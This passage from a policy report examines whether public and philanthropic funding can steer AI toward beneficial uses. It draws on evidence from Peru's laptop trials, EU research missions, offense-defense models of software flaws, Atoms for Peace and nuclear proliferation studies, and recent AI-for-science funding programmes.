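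Unusually for a programme of this size, the government allowed a randomised trial. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 209 rural primary schools that received laptops with 110 that did not. Because the schools were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups probably came from the laptops. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In the previous week, 82 percent of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, against 26 percent in the others.

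Pupils with laptops scored almost the same in maths and language as pupils without them. The estimated gain was 0.003 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary), with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. Pupils with laptops did somewhat better in tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed, by about as much as a child normally gains in five months. But that result could have been due to chance, and in the version published in 2017 Cristia and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive.

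In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether schools had needed more time to learn how to use the machines. They used ten years of official records on a separate sample of 531 schools.

| | First trial | Long-run trial |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without laptops | 209 and 110 | 296 and 235 |
| Period | About 15 months | Up to 10 years |
| School test scores | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |
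| Reasoning and other cognitive skills | Small gain, inconclusive | No gain |
| Progress through school | No effect on enrolment | Slightly fewer pupils advanced each year, with no significant effect on finishing school or entering university |

The long-run trial was precise enough to rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade test scores. Its one weakness was that the government began giving some laptops to the comparison schools in 2011. But *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a 2026 summary by Cueto and colleagues, reports the same results for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

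Teachers are the most likely explanation. The programme offered them 40 hours of training, and teachers in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have received some. The training did not improve their computer skills, and they used the laptops only slightly more in class. Almost none of the laptops' 39 applications related directly to the maths or language curriculum. Bajak adds that fewer than 1 percent of the schools in the first trial had an internet connection and that some did not have enough electricity.

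Oscar Becerra, who ran the programme until 2011, defended it in *An Alternative Reading of the IADB Study on Peru's OLPC Implementation*, saying that raising test scores had never been the main aim. A 2007 assessment had found that 92 percent of Peruvian teachers lacked basic mathematical reasoning, and improving the teaching force would take at least ten years. He preferred to give children modern tools in the meantime. He saw the cognitive gains as a foundation and expected skills learned on the laptops to transfer easily to other computers.

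This was a reasonable defence in 2012, but the long-run trial contradicts most of it. The cognitive gains did not appear in the second sample. Pupils became much better at using the programme's own laptops, but only slightly better with desktop computers and no better with the internet. Supporters can also say that Peru ignored the project's principles, which called for internet access and for every child to take a laptop home. Uruguay followed those principles more closely, but a study of its programme found no effect on finishing secondary school or going on to higher education (cited in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, an earlier draft by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024).

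The same draft reports more encouraging evidence from elsewhere. Learning software has raised test scores in several trials, especially where pupils used it after school, which gave them extra teaching time. Peruvian schools that gained internet access improved only slightly in the first year, but by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years. In the terms used for defensive technology, Peru had cut the cost of the equipment but left most of the adoption lag in place. The question of whether teachers can use the product arose again with South Korea's AI textbooks.

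### Missions that exclude too little

The European Union explicitly adopted mission-oriented policy. In 2021 it launched five missions within Horizon Europe, its main research programme, all due by 2030. They aim to help at least 150 regions become resilient to climate change, make 100 cities climate-neutral, restore Europe's oceans and waters, create 100 sites for testing ways to keep soil healthy, and improve the lives of more than three million people through cancer prevention and treatment.

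These goals include numerical targets but do not always specify how to meet them. A better drug, a screening programme and a counselling service could all improve the lives of people with cancer, and so could many things that health services were going to do anyway. The Commission later began preparing another mission around its New European Bauhaus initiative, whose official aim, as reproduced by EUbusiness, is to create "beautiful, sustainable, and inclusive places, products and ways of living". Almost any architect could argue that a project meets that aim.

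The European Commission reviewed the programme in July 2023 in *EU Missions two years on*, and announced in a press release that the missions were on track for 2030. According to IEU Monitoring, the review also identified difficulties in each mission and proposed raising the missions' share of the relevant research budget from 10 to 11 percent, or just over €3 billion for 2024 to 2027. The Commission was assessing its own programme after only two years, so the review could provide more evidence about the programme's organisation than about its effects.

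A later, much broader evaluation examined Horizon Europe's contribution to the green transition. The consultancy Technopolis Group's *Critical optimism* describes this work, which runs to more than 4,000 pages and covers about 1,000 projects and 21 partnerships as well as the missions. So many schemes overlap that it is difficult to tell what the missions added. The European Court of Auditors plans to report in 2027 on whether Horizon Europe's governance causes bottlenecks or inefficiencies.

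The budget is also small for the goals. Split evenly, €3 billion over four years gives each mission about €150 million a year. If the cities mission divided its share among 100 cities, each would get €1.5 million a year, which would cover little of the cost of replacing heating systems and buses. The missions therefore depend on persuading national governments, city councils and private investors to spend far more of their own money.

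Academic critics have mostly questioned the idea behind such missions. Iris Wanzenböck and colleagues argued in 2020 that social problems differ in how far people agree on what the problem is and how to solve it. A mission can organise work where people broadly agree on both, but otherwise the sponsor has to either settle a political argument first or choose wording vague enough for everybody to accept. In *Innovation Without Entrepreneurship* (2022), the economist Johan Larsson objected that officials lack both the knowledge to choose good solutions and the incentive to abandon bad ones. Clinch River is a good example of the second problem.

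Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), against the charge that governments are bad at choosing technologies, that failure is a normal part of innovation and that people should judge a public funder on its whole portfolio, as they would a venture capitalist. The US government lost most of a $535 million loan it had guaranteed to the solar company Solyndra, but it also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid early. She thinks the mistake was that taxpayers bore the losses without sharing in the gains. She and Rainer Kattel have also argued that missions need skilled public agencies that can experiment and learn, and that many governments have let such agencies decline.

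Mazzucato answers the charge of vagueness by saying that a proper mission has a measurable target and a deadline, which make it much narrower than a grand challenge such as climate change. This is a fair defence of the idea, and it counts against the Bauhaus proposal. But her 2018 report for the European Commission gave 100 carbon-neutral cities by 2030 as an example of a good mission, and the EU adopted nearly the same goal. If the cities miss it, her supporters could still blame weak agencies or too little money. They could explain away every failure like this unless they say beforehand how much money and authority a mission requires.

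### Judging programmes by their results

These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because they were chosen for having failed. Cohen and Noll's count of four failures out of six cannot be used either, because they chose large and prominent programmes. A proper estimate would start from a list of every programme launched in a given period, including small and little-known ones. The cases do show how programmes can fail, but a feature they share may be just as common among successes. For example, Apollo also spread its contracts across the country, and it reached the Moon.

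The cases in this section also don't include programmes that achieved their immediate aim but did harm. Critics say this of Atoms for Peace, the American scheme to share civilian nuclear technology. In all the cases here, the main loss was money and time.

Whether a programme looks like a failure often depends on when people judge it. The Great Plains plant was an embarrassment in 1985. Three years later the government sold it to an electricity cooperative for a small fraction of what it had cost, and it went on producing gas for decades. Taxpayers got a poor return, but the plant was a lasting source of knowledge about making gas from coal. Cancer research also looked worse in 1986 than it does today. One Laptop per Child looks worse now than it did at first, because its most promising early result disappeared in the longer trial.

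By-products make it even harder to judge whether a programme failed. Almost any programme that employs hundreds of scientists will produce something useful, so a fair assessment compares its results with what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. Defenders of the Fifth Generation project and the War on Cancer rarely make this comparison.

Cohen's standard avoids some of these difficulties because it depends on what officials knew at the time. By 1975 they had good evidence against building Clinch River, however uranium prices might change over the following century. For an AI programme, her standard would require the sponsor to state at the start which results would lead it to stop or change course, and to give that decision to someone whose budget does not depend on the programme continuing.

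## Whether beneficial uses can be separated from dangerous ones

The third premise is that funders and developers can advance a favoured use of AI without advancing dangerous uses equally. If attackers gain as much from a programme as defenders do, it can meet its goal and still leave the world no safer. Critics doubt the premise because people disagree about which technologies are defensive, one capability often serves both attack and defence, and even a harmless product may speed up AI development in general. Governments faced similar problems in the 1950s, when the United States began to share civilian nuclear technology, and researchers have since studied the results in detail.

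### Disagreement about what is defensive

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen shares Bostrom's aim but questions whether the category is clear enough to guide funding. When he discussed examples with thoughtful, well-informed people, many said the answer was obvious, but their answers contradicted one another.

Two of his five examples are military. One is a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. It can devastate another country, but it exists to deter anyone from attacking first. Whether it mainly serves defence depends on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first.

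Even a seemingly protective technology, such as the "Star Wars" missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s, can make it safer for its owner to strike first. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield does little against a full attack, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles, it can stop the remaining 100. The rival may therefore do something rash before the shield is finished.

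The other examples are civilian technologies. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI, but might also let companies or governments influence what users think. A vaccine protects people from disease, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing the disease, or withhold the vaccine from a group it wanted to harm. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might limit global warming. But Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let individuals change the climate drastically on their own, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it.

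Some of these examples are more troubling than others. Nielsen thinks vaccines, for instance, are clearly protective on balance. But in all five, the effect depends heavily on who controls the technology and how they use it. A funder therefore has to judge a vaccine or a model together with its owner, its licence and its likely users.

Judgements about which technologies reduce risk can differ widely. In 2002, Bostrom argued that superintelligence and surveillance could reduce it. He expected superintelligence to shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive nanobots and the arrival of defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people now would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether opinion simply follows whichever danger is getting attention,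 which was nanotechnology in 2002 and AI in 2024. Yet he is gradually coming to think that using superintelligence for protective work may be essential. He expects surveillance to increase risk unless people design it very differently.

The people who classify a technology often have an interest in the answer. Companies may be hoping for a subsidy, and defence ministries can call almost any weapon a deterrent. Nielsen also identifies a less obvious interest among technologists. Differential technology development assumes that the remedy for dangerous technology is more technology, which shifts power towards the people who understand and build it. Engineers who disagree about much else may share that assumption, while people who have little say over technology may not.

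Customers cannot settle the question either. Nielsen points out that markets improve safety quickly when a product visibly harms its own buyers. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do far worse when the harm is delayed or hard to measure, or when it falls on outsiders. For example, the victims of a cyberattack usually did not buy the AI system that made it possible.

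As a partial remedy, Nielsen proposes that independent people from varied backgrounds regularly assess each line of work. He suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and historical studies of technologies that had surprising effects might help. A funder could apply this by paying in stages and commissioning a new review before each one. That would correct some mistakes, but stopping future work cannot withdraw a method that researchers have already published, so the review before release is the most important.

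His objection is also weaker for existing technologies. He accepts that people can often tell whether a current technology raises or lowers risk, and gives fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear cases of protection. This is hardest to judge for new technologies with long-term effects. The objection therefore applies much less to funding repairs for known software flaws than to funding a new kind of AI.

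### What happens when both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives reason to doubt Bostrom's view that helping attack and defence equally is neutral for security. It examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, and finds that this can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

If a wall covers only half a border, for example, an invader can walk round it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's Maginot Line illustrates this. The fortifications covered only part of the eastern frontier, apparently in part because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been easier to defend.

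They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defenders independently find *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equally good tools on both sides, the results are as follows.

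| Flaws found by each side | Expected number known only to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 |

When each side finds three flaws, there is a 70 percent chance that the defenders missed any given one of the attacker's three. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that, the defenders find so many that the attacker has few left to exploit. A flaw-finding tool that everyone receives at once could therefore make software less secure at first and more secure later.

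The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automation uncertain. In the long term, they expect automation to benefit defenders if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

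In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once defenders find it, but Anthropic and its partners found flaws much faster than anyone could patch them. Suppose defenders repair only 60 percent of the flaws they find. If each side finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker can exploit 3.5. If each side finds all ten, the attacker can exploit four. Going from five to ten through better tools alone therefore leaves defenders slightly worse off, and they would gain more from faster repairs.

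This pattern does not hold in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is unlikely in missile defence, because an attacker can keep adding missiles aimed at the same city and the defenders may never be able to cover everything. Even in software, nobody knows how many flaws remain, so a funder cannot easily tell whether a better tool will help attackers or defenders more. It is safer to favour defenders directly, by giving them the tool first or paying for repairs.

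### What a sector label leaves out

Labels such as "AI for health" and "AI for education" describe the intended customer but give little information about what else a general-purpose model can do. A model that helps a hospital summarise research, write software and plan a complicated study needs abilities that are also useful outside medicine. Even without AI, NIH grants for research on one disease often led to patents related to others.

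Biology has the same difficulty. Knowledge of how a disease spreads and how the body resists it helps scientists design vaccines, but it could also help someone cause an outbreak. Developers can try to remove the most dangerous knowledge from a model's training data, but removing everything that has a harmful use would make the model less useful for medicine.

A label is more informative when the system is narrow. A program trained only to find tumours in chest X-rays has few other uses. A label is also more reliable for a finished product than for the method used to make it. A dose of vaccine protects one person, but a model that designs vaccines may be able to design other things.

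But selling a product can still reveal how to make it. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Belfer Center, 2017) cites the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine as a case where failure to recognise dual use led to deaths. Britain agreed to sell Nene engines to the Soviet Union in 1946. Soviet engineers copied the design, and their version powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American aircraft in the Korean War.

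### Indirect acceleration of AI

A product with no dangerous uses could still contribute to danger by speeding up AI development as a whole. Its sales may pay for more research, its users may supply training data, and its success may attract investors. People who think society needs more time to prepare for advanced AI would see this as a drawback.

Forethought replies that some applications are peripheral to core AI progress. For example, a tool for automated negotiation could speed up AI by adding to enthusiasm and investment, but could also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other work. Forethought expects the net effect of such tools to be very small compared with their direct benefits. It is more cautious about applications that automate research, because success in one field may help automate research in others.

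An AI tutor for schoolchildren mostly counts as a peripheral application. Suppose a model developer gets 2 percent of its income from tutoring and spends all its income on research, and that progress is proportional to spending. The tutoring income would then bring a year's progress forward by about a week. The real effect would probably be smaller, because research usually has diminishing returns and some schools would have spent the money on other AI products. A single subsidised tutor would supply only a small part of that 2 percent.

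The tutor's data could matter more than its revenue, because millions of worked mathematics problems, with records of which explanations succeeded, might help a developer train models that reason better in general. A funder can limit this by barring the company from using pupils' data to train other models, which would also protect pupils' privacy.

An automated-research tool is much harder to defend as peripheral. Suppose a foundation pays for a malaria research system that reads papers, proposes experiments, writes code and analyses the results. AI researchers do all of these things too. They may benefit more from the system, because many of their experiments run entirely on computers, while malaria researchers have to wait for parasites to grow and patients to recover. In terms of the exposure window, the fraction *s* of the gain that spills over to the other use could be above 1.

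The foundation could reduce the spillover by funding the parts that only malaria research needs, such as measurements of how the parasite responds to different compounds, or laboratory equipment for testing them. This would probably speed up the work less than a complete research system would, but much more of the gain would stay in malaria research.

Work with a protective purpose can still speed up AI development. Nielsen and others have argued that some AI safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. AI companies often say that they need to build more capable systems to learn how to control them. Nielsen thinks they may be right, but that building these systems may also make the overall situation less stable.

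Forethought compares the benefit of having an application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be after a delay. It does not try to settle how harmful faster AI progress would be, because people disagree so much about it. The answer can change over time, since giving up useful applications means losing more as AI comes to influence more of what matters. Forethought's argument is reasonable for the tutor, but it rests on judgement rather than measurements of how much any application has sped up AI.

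### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Until then, the United States had tried to keep nuclear technology secret, but the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* explains that American officials also feared a propaganda defeat if the Soviet Union was the first to offer peaceful nuclear help to poorer countries.

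Congress changed the law in August 1954 to allow nuclear exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The government released hundreds of secret studies and opened a school for foreign scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by 1962 the United States had given grants for 26 research reactors, which are used for training and experiments, not to generate electricity. It had also given equipment grants to 19 other countries and trained hundreds of foreign students.

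Electricity, the main benefit of nuclear technology, took much longer to arrive than officials had hoped. In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, predicted that the next generation would have power "too cheap to meter". But by early 1961, a joint programme to build nuclear power plants in western Europe had received only one proposal. Meanwhile, the knowledge and research reactors that could contribute to a weapons programme spread quickly.

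India was among the most enthusiastic participants. Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called Cirus, and in 1955 the United States sold India ten tons of heavy water, which this type of reactor needs to sustain a nuclear reaction. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2012) notes that Canada intended the reactor exclusively for peaceful purposes. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the agreement's safeguards as minimal. India insisted on being free to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", and it counted explosions among them.

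American officials had some warning that India might make nuclear weapons. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls even India would start making weapons once it had plutonium. Earlier that year Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, had asked for technical information about the effects of nuclear explosions. He also asked for an American power reactor without the usual safeguards. The United States refused both requests, but American officials never suspected that he was trying to produce weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

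In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from its Cirus research reactor. By then the United States had given India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants, three-quarters of which went to a power station at Tarapur. The size of a grant was therefore a poor guide to its danger.

Weak enforcement was partly to blame. American rules normally required recipients to accept inspections and to return used fuel, from which they could otherwise extract plutonium. Officials did not apply these rules strictly, and other suppliers were even more relaxed. Officials also paid too little attention to the security fears that gave some recipient governments a reason to want a bomb.

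The programme also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and enforces safeguards that made later weapons programmes harder to hide. The Arms Control Association credits these arrangements with helping to detect and defeat attempts to divert civilian technology in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of the technology would have spread without American help, since Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had reasons to export it.

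### Fuhrmann and Miller on civilian nuclear help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

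Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about nuclear power. He counted 28 countries that had built or begun to build power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five already had an energy programme, and only Argentina had an operating power reactor.

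He also compared countries' yearly chance of starting a weapons programme. It was 0.17 percent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent for the others. When he included reactors under construction, the pattern reversed, and the chance was 0.51 percent for countries with an energy programme and 0.20 percent for those without one. But the 0.51 percent figure rests on only about four weapons programmes, and one of them, Iran's, began while work on the country's power reactor had stopped.

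After Miller adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds were about 40 percent higher for countries with energy programmes, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Among countries that sought the bomb, four of nine with energy programmes obtained it, compared with three of eight without. With so few cases, a moderate effect in either direction could go undetected, as Miller partly acknowledges.

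The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Miller examined only power reactors, while Fuhrmann examined all kinds of cooperation. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, a type Miller deliberately excluded. His results are therefore good evidence against a large danger from power stations, but they do not show that training and research reactors were safe. Fuhrmann's results may overstate the danger, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help.

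Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that political restraints work against this advantage. Foreign purchases, visible reactors and regular inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch. Israel and North Korea built their bombs without nuclear power programmes. Iraq made considerable progress in secret during the 1980s, while the Central Intelligence Agency wrongly expected it to need a large foreign reactor.

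Countries with nuclear power stations also have more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that relied on imported fuel could lose part of its electricity supply if it were caught building a bomb. After India's nuclear test, suppliers increased their leverage by requiring buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those built without foreign help. The United States introduced this requirement in 1978, and the main group of supplier countries did so in 1992.

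Monitoring and continued dependence on suppliers thus did most to separate nuclear power from weapons. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can likewise watch for misuse and withdraw access, as a supplier can stop deliveries of fuel. It gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

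Sharing can also give a rival a reason not to develop the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models two countries, one of which starts ahead, competing to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Smaller discoveries bring immediate benefits, but research carries a risk of accidents that harm both countries.

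Under the bargain, the country that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both return to racing. While it holds, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

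Whether the bargain holds depends largely on the value of the smaller discoveries:

- **If their value is low,** a follower that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes even without a bargain.
- **If their value is moderate,** a bargain may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close would rather try to win, while a leader that is very far ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. The stakes must also be high.
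- **If their value is too high,** no bargain works at any distance, because each side gains too much by breaking it.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the follower is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three behind, the leader stops sharing. When they reduce the penalty for losing the race to a quarter of its original level, the bargain fails whatever the gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to avoid it by sharing.

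A leader can sometimes get a follower to stop racing by sharing technology when paying the follower would fail. A follower that accepts money and stops research falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager also found that a bargain can survive when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying, though in fewer circumstances.

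Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty committed its members to sharing peaceful nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and other countries demanded something in return. Some scholars deny that the treaty was such a bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping every country that gave up weapons, and it helped some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise to share technology was still essential in persuading other countries to accept the treaty. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances and security guarantees.

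The model gives less reason for optimism about threats from criminals or terrorists, who have no leading research programme to give up and no lasting relationship to protect. It also assumes that the leader's testing has made the shared technology safe, which may be true of accidents but not of deliberate misuse. India obtained its reactor before the treaty existed and never joined it. In a bargain of this kind, the leader must therefore make help conditional on restraint from the start and be able to withdraw future help if the other side breaks its promise.

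### Four tests for a proposed use

A funder cannot eliminate spillover, but it can look for it before spending money.

1. **Shared capability.** How much of what the money buys would an attacker also need? The funder should ask specialists in attack as well as experts in the intended field, and should examine the actual dataset, model or equipment instead of the sector label.
2. **Copying.** Who could reproduce the result, and how soon? Anyone can copy a published model in hours. By contrast, Nielsen reports that competitors might need well over a decade to match the most advanced chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML.
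3. **First adopters.** Who will use the result first? If attackers would adopt it faster than defenders, the funder could arrange early access for defenders or pay for installation.
4. **General progress.** Would the work also speed up AI research, through its methods, data or revenue?

| Proposed use | Shared capability | Who can copy it | Likely first adopters | Effect on general AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
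| Reading tutor | Little beyond the underlying model | Competitors, with little danger | Schools and families | Small |
| Vaccine factory | Some, in equipment and skills | Organisations with trained staff and money | Health agencies | Negligible |
| Software flaw finder | Nearly all | Anyone, if its makers publish it | Attackers, unless defenders get a head start | Moderate, if it improves coding |
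| General research tool | A great deal | Anyone, if its makers publish the model | Fields that can experiment on computers | Potentially large |

The tests have to be considered together. A tool that finds flaws does badly on shared capability, but it may still be worth funding if its makers keep control of it and defenders can install repairs before attackers have an equivalent. It is a much worse investment if the makers intend to publish it immediately. The Cirus reactor would have failed the first two tests in 1955, because it could make plutonium and Canada could not take back the knowledge that Indian engineers gained from running it. Stricter terms on its used fuel would have dealt with only the plutonium.

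## Directing AI into health, education and science

A reading tutor or a clinic assistant gives an attacker little that ordinary models do not already offer, so the main worry is adoption rather than spillover. Whether these tools do any good depends on the fourth premise, that people adopt the favoured uses in time. Pupils and patients gain nothing if teachers and doctors ignore a tool, and may end up worse off if people use it badly. By late 2026 several governments and foundations had announced large programmes for such uses, and researchers had finished enough randomised trials to give some idea of how much the tools help.

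### Who is steering, and with what money

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. It began at the Department of Energy, and more than 15 federal agencies have since joined. In July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the programme (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The agencies offer research grants, datasets and laboratories, and a shared platform connects researchers to supercomputers and AI tools.

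The sums that agencies have actually awarded are harder to establish than the sums committed. The first awards came to over $320 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The following March the department invited bids for another $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026), and in July it chose 278 projects. Skinner, writing for the State Science and Technology Institute, reports that those projects alone will share up to $5 billion, whereas the White House uses that figure for the whole government. The White House's version seems more plausible, since the department's call was for $293 million. Some of the money will also take years to arrive, such as the $400 million that the National Science Foundation is spreading over four years for 20 automated laboratories.

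Part of the money comes from other research. A White House science strategy published in July 2026 proposes to redirect billions of dollars from universities to individual scientists and AI projects, out of a federal research budget of about $200 billion a year (Chow 2026, *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*). Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed Genesis but complained that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and proposed a 7 percent cut to the Department of Energy's science office, AIP reports. If a laboratory loses a chemistry grant and wins one for AI in chemistry, the country gains much less than the second grant suggests.

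The White House listed 18 new challenges for the mission. Four concern health, including childhood cancer, and none concerns education. Three concern nuclear weapons or nuclear forensics, including one to speed up the design and testing of weapon components. "AI for science" can therefore include weapons work, which makes it an even looser label than "AI for health".

China relies more on targets for adoption. In August 2025 its State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan sets no single budget, and officials can meet a penetration target without showing that education or health improved.

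The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, adopted in October 2025, covers ten groups of industries and the public sector. It includes health centres that use AI for screening. The Commission promised to mobilise about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes. Divided equally, that would be about €90 million for each of the 11 areas.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT, has far more money to give. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, or ways to reduce the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. The foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a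 New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's giving then grew quickly. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a 2026 promise to invest at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved grants totalling that amount over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At that pace it would take about 17 years to approve the full $25 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but if it were, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

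Jacob Trefethen, whose list of undelivered medical technologies IFP cites, now writes about the foundation's health grants. His *AI for Alzheimer's* describes more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions for work including new data and drug design. The foundation also gave $50 million to 163 American community groups, arts organisations and news outlets, listed in *Supporting Communities* (2026). These recipients can spend the money as they like, so the grants support the organisations themselves more than any particular use of AI.

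In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in African countries by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. They promised $50 million in money, technology and technical help, or about $50,000 per clinic. Part of that is technology, so less than $50,000 per clinic is available for training staff or repairing an internet connection.

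### A small share of AI spending

Private companies spend far more. In February 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but data centres and chips account for most of the growth.

| Spender | Sum | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments, some lasting several years |
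| Genesis Mission, outside partners | More than $800 million | Commitments, partly in computing credits and access to models |
| Apply AI, European Union | About €1 billion | Money promised, mostly from existing programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | Grants approved in eight months of 2026 |
| Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million | Money, technology and help until 2028 |
| US military, autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | Budget request for one year, 2026 |
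| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | At least $490 billion | Forecast capital spending for one year, 2026 |

The figure for outside partners comes from the Department of Energy (2026). The five civilian sums total about $8 billion. Even if all of that were spent in one year, the three companies planned to spend about 60 times as much in a single year. The OpenAI Foundation's entire $25 billion, paid out at once, would equal only about 5 percent of the companies' forecast.

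Military spending is also growing faster than spending on most civilian programmes. The American military requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026, the first year it listed that spending separately. The sum covers drones and ships as well as software. Skinner reports that even within Genesis, the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) expects its contribution to rise from over $200 million in the 2026 budget year to over $1.3 billion in the next.

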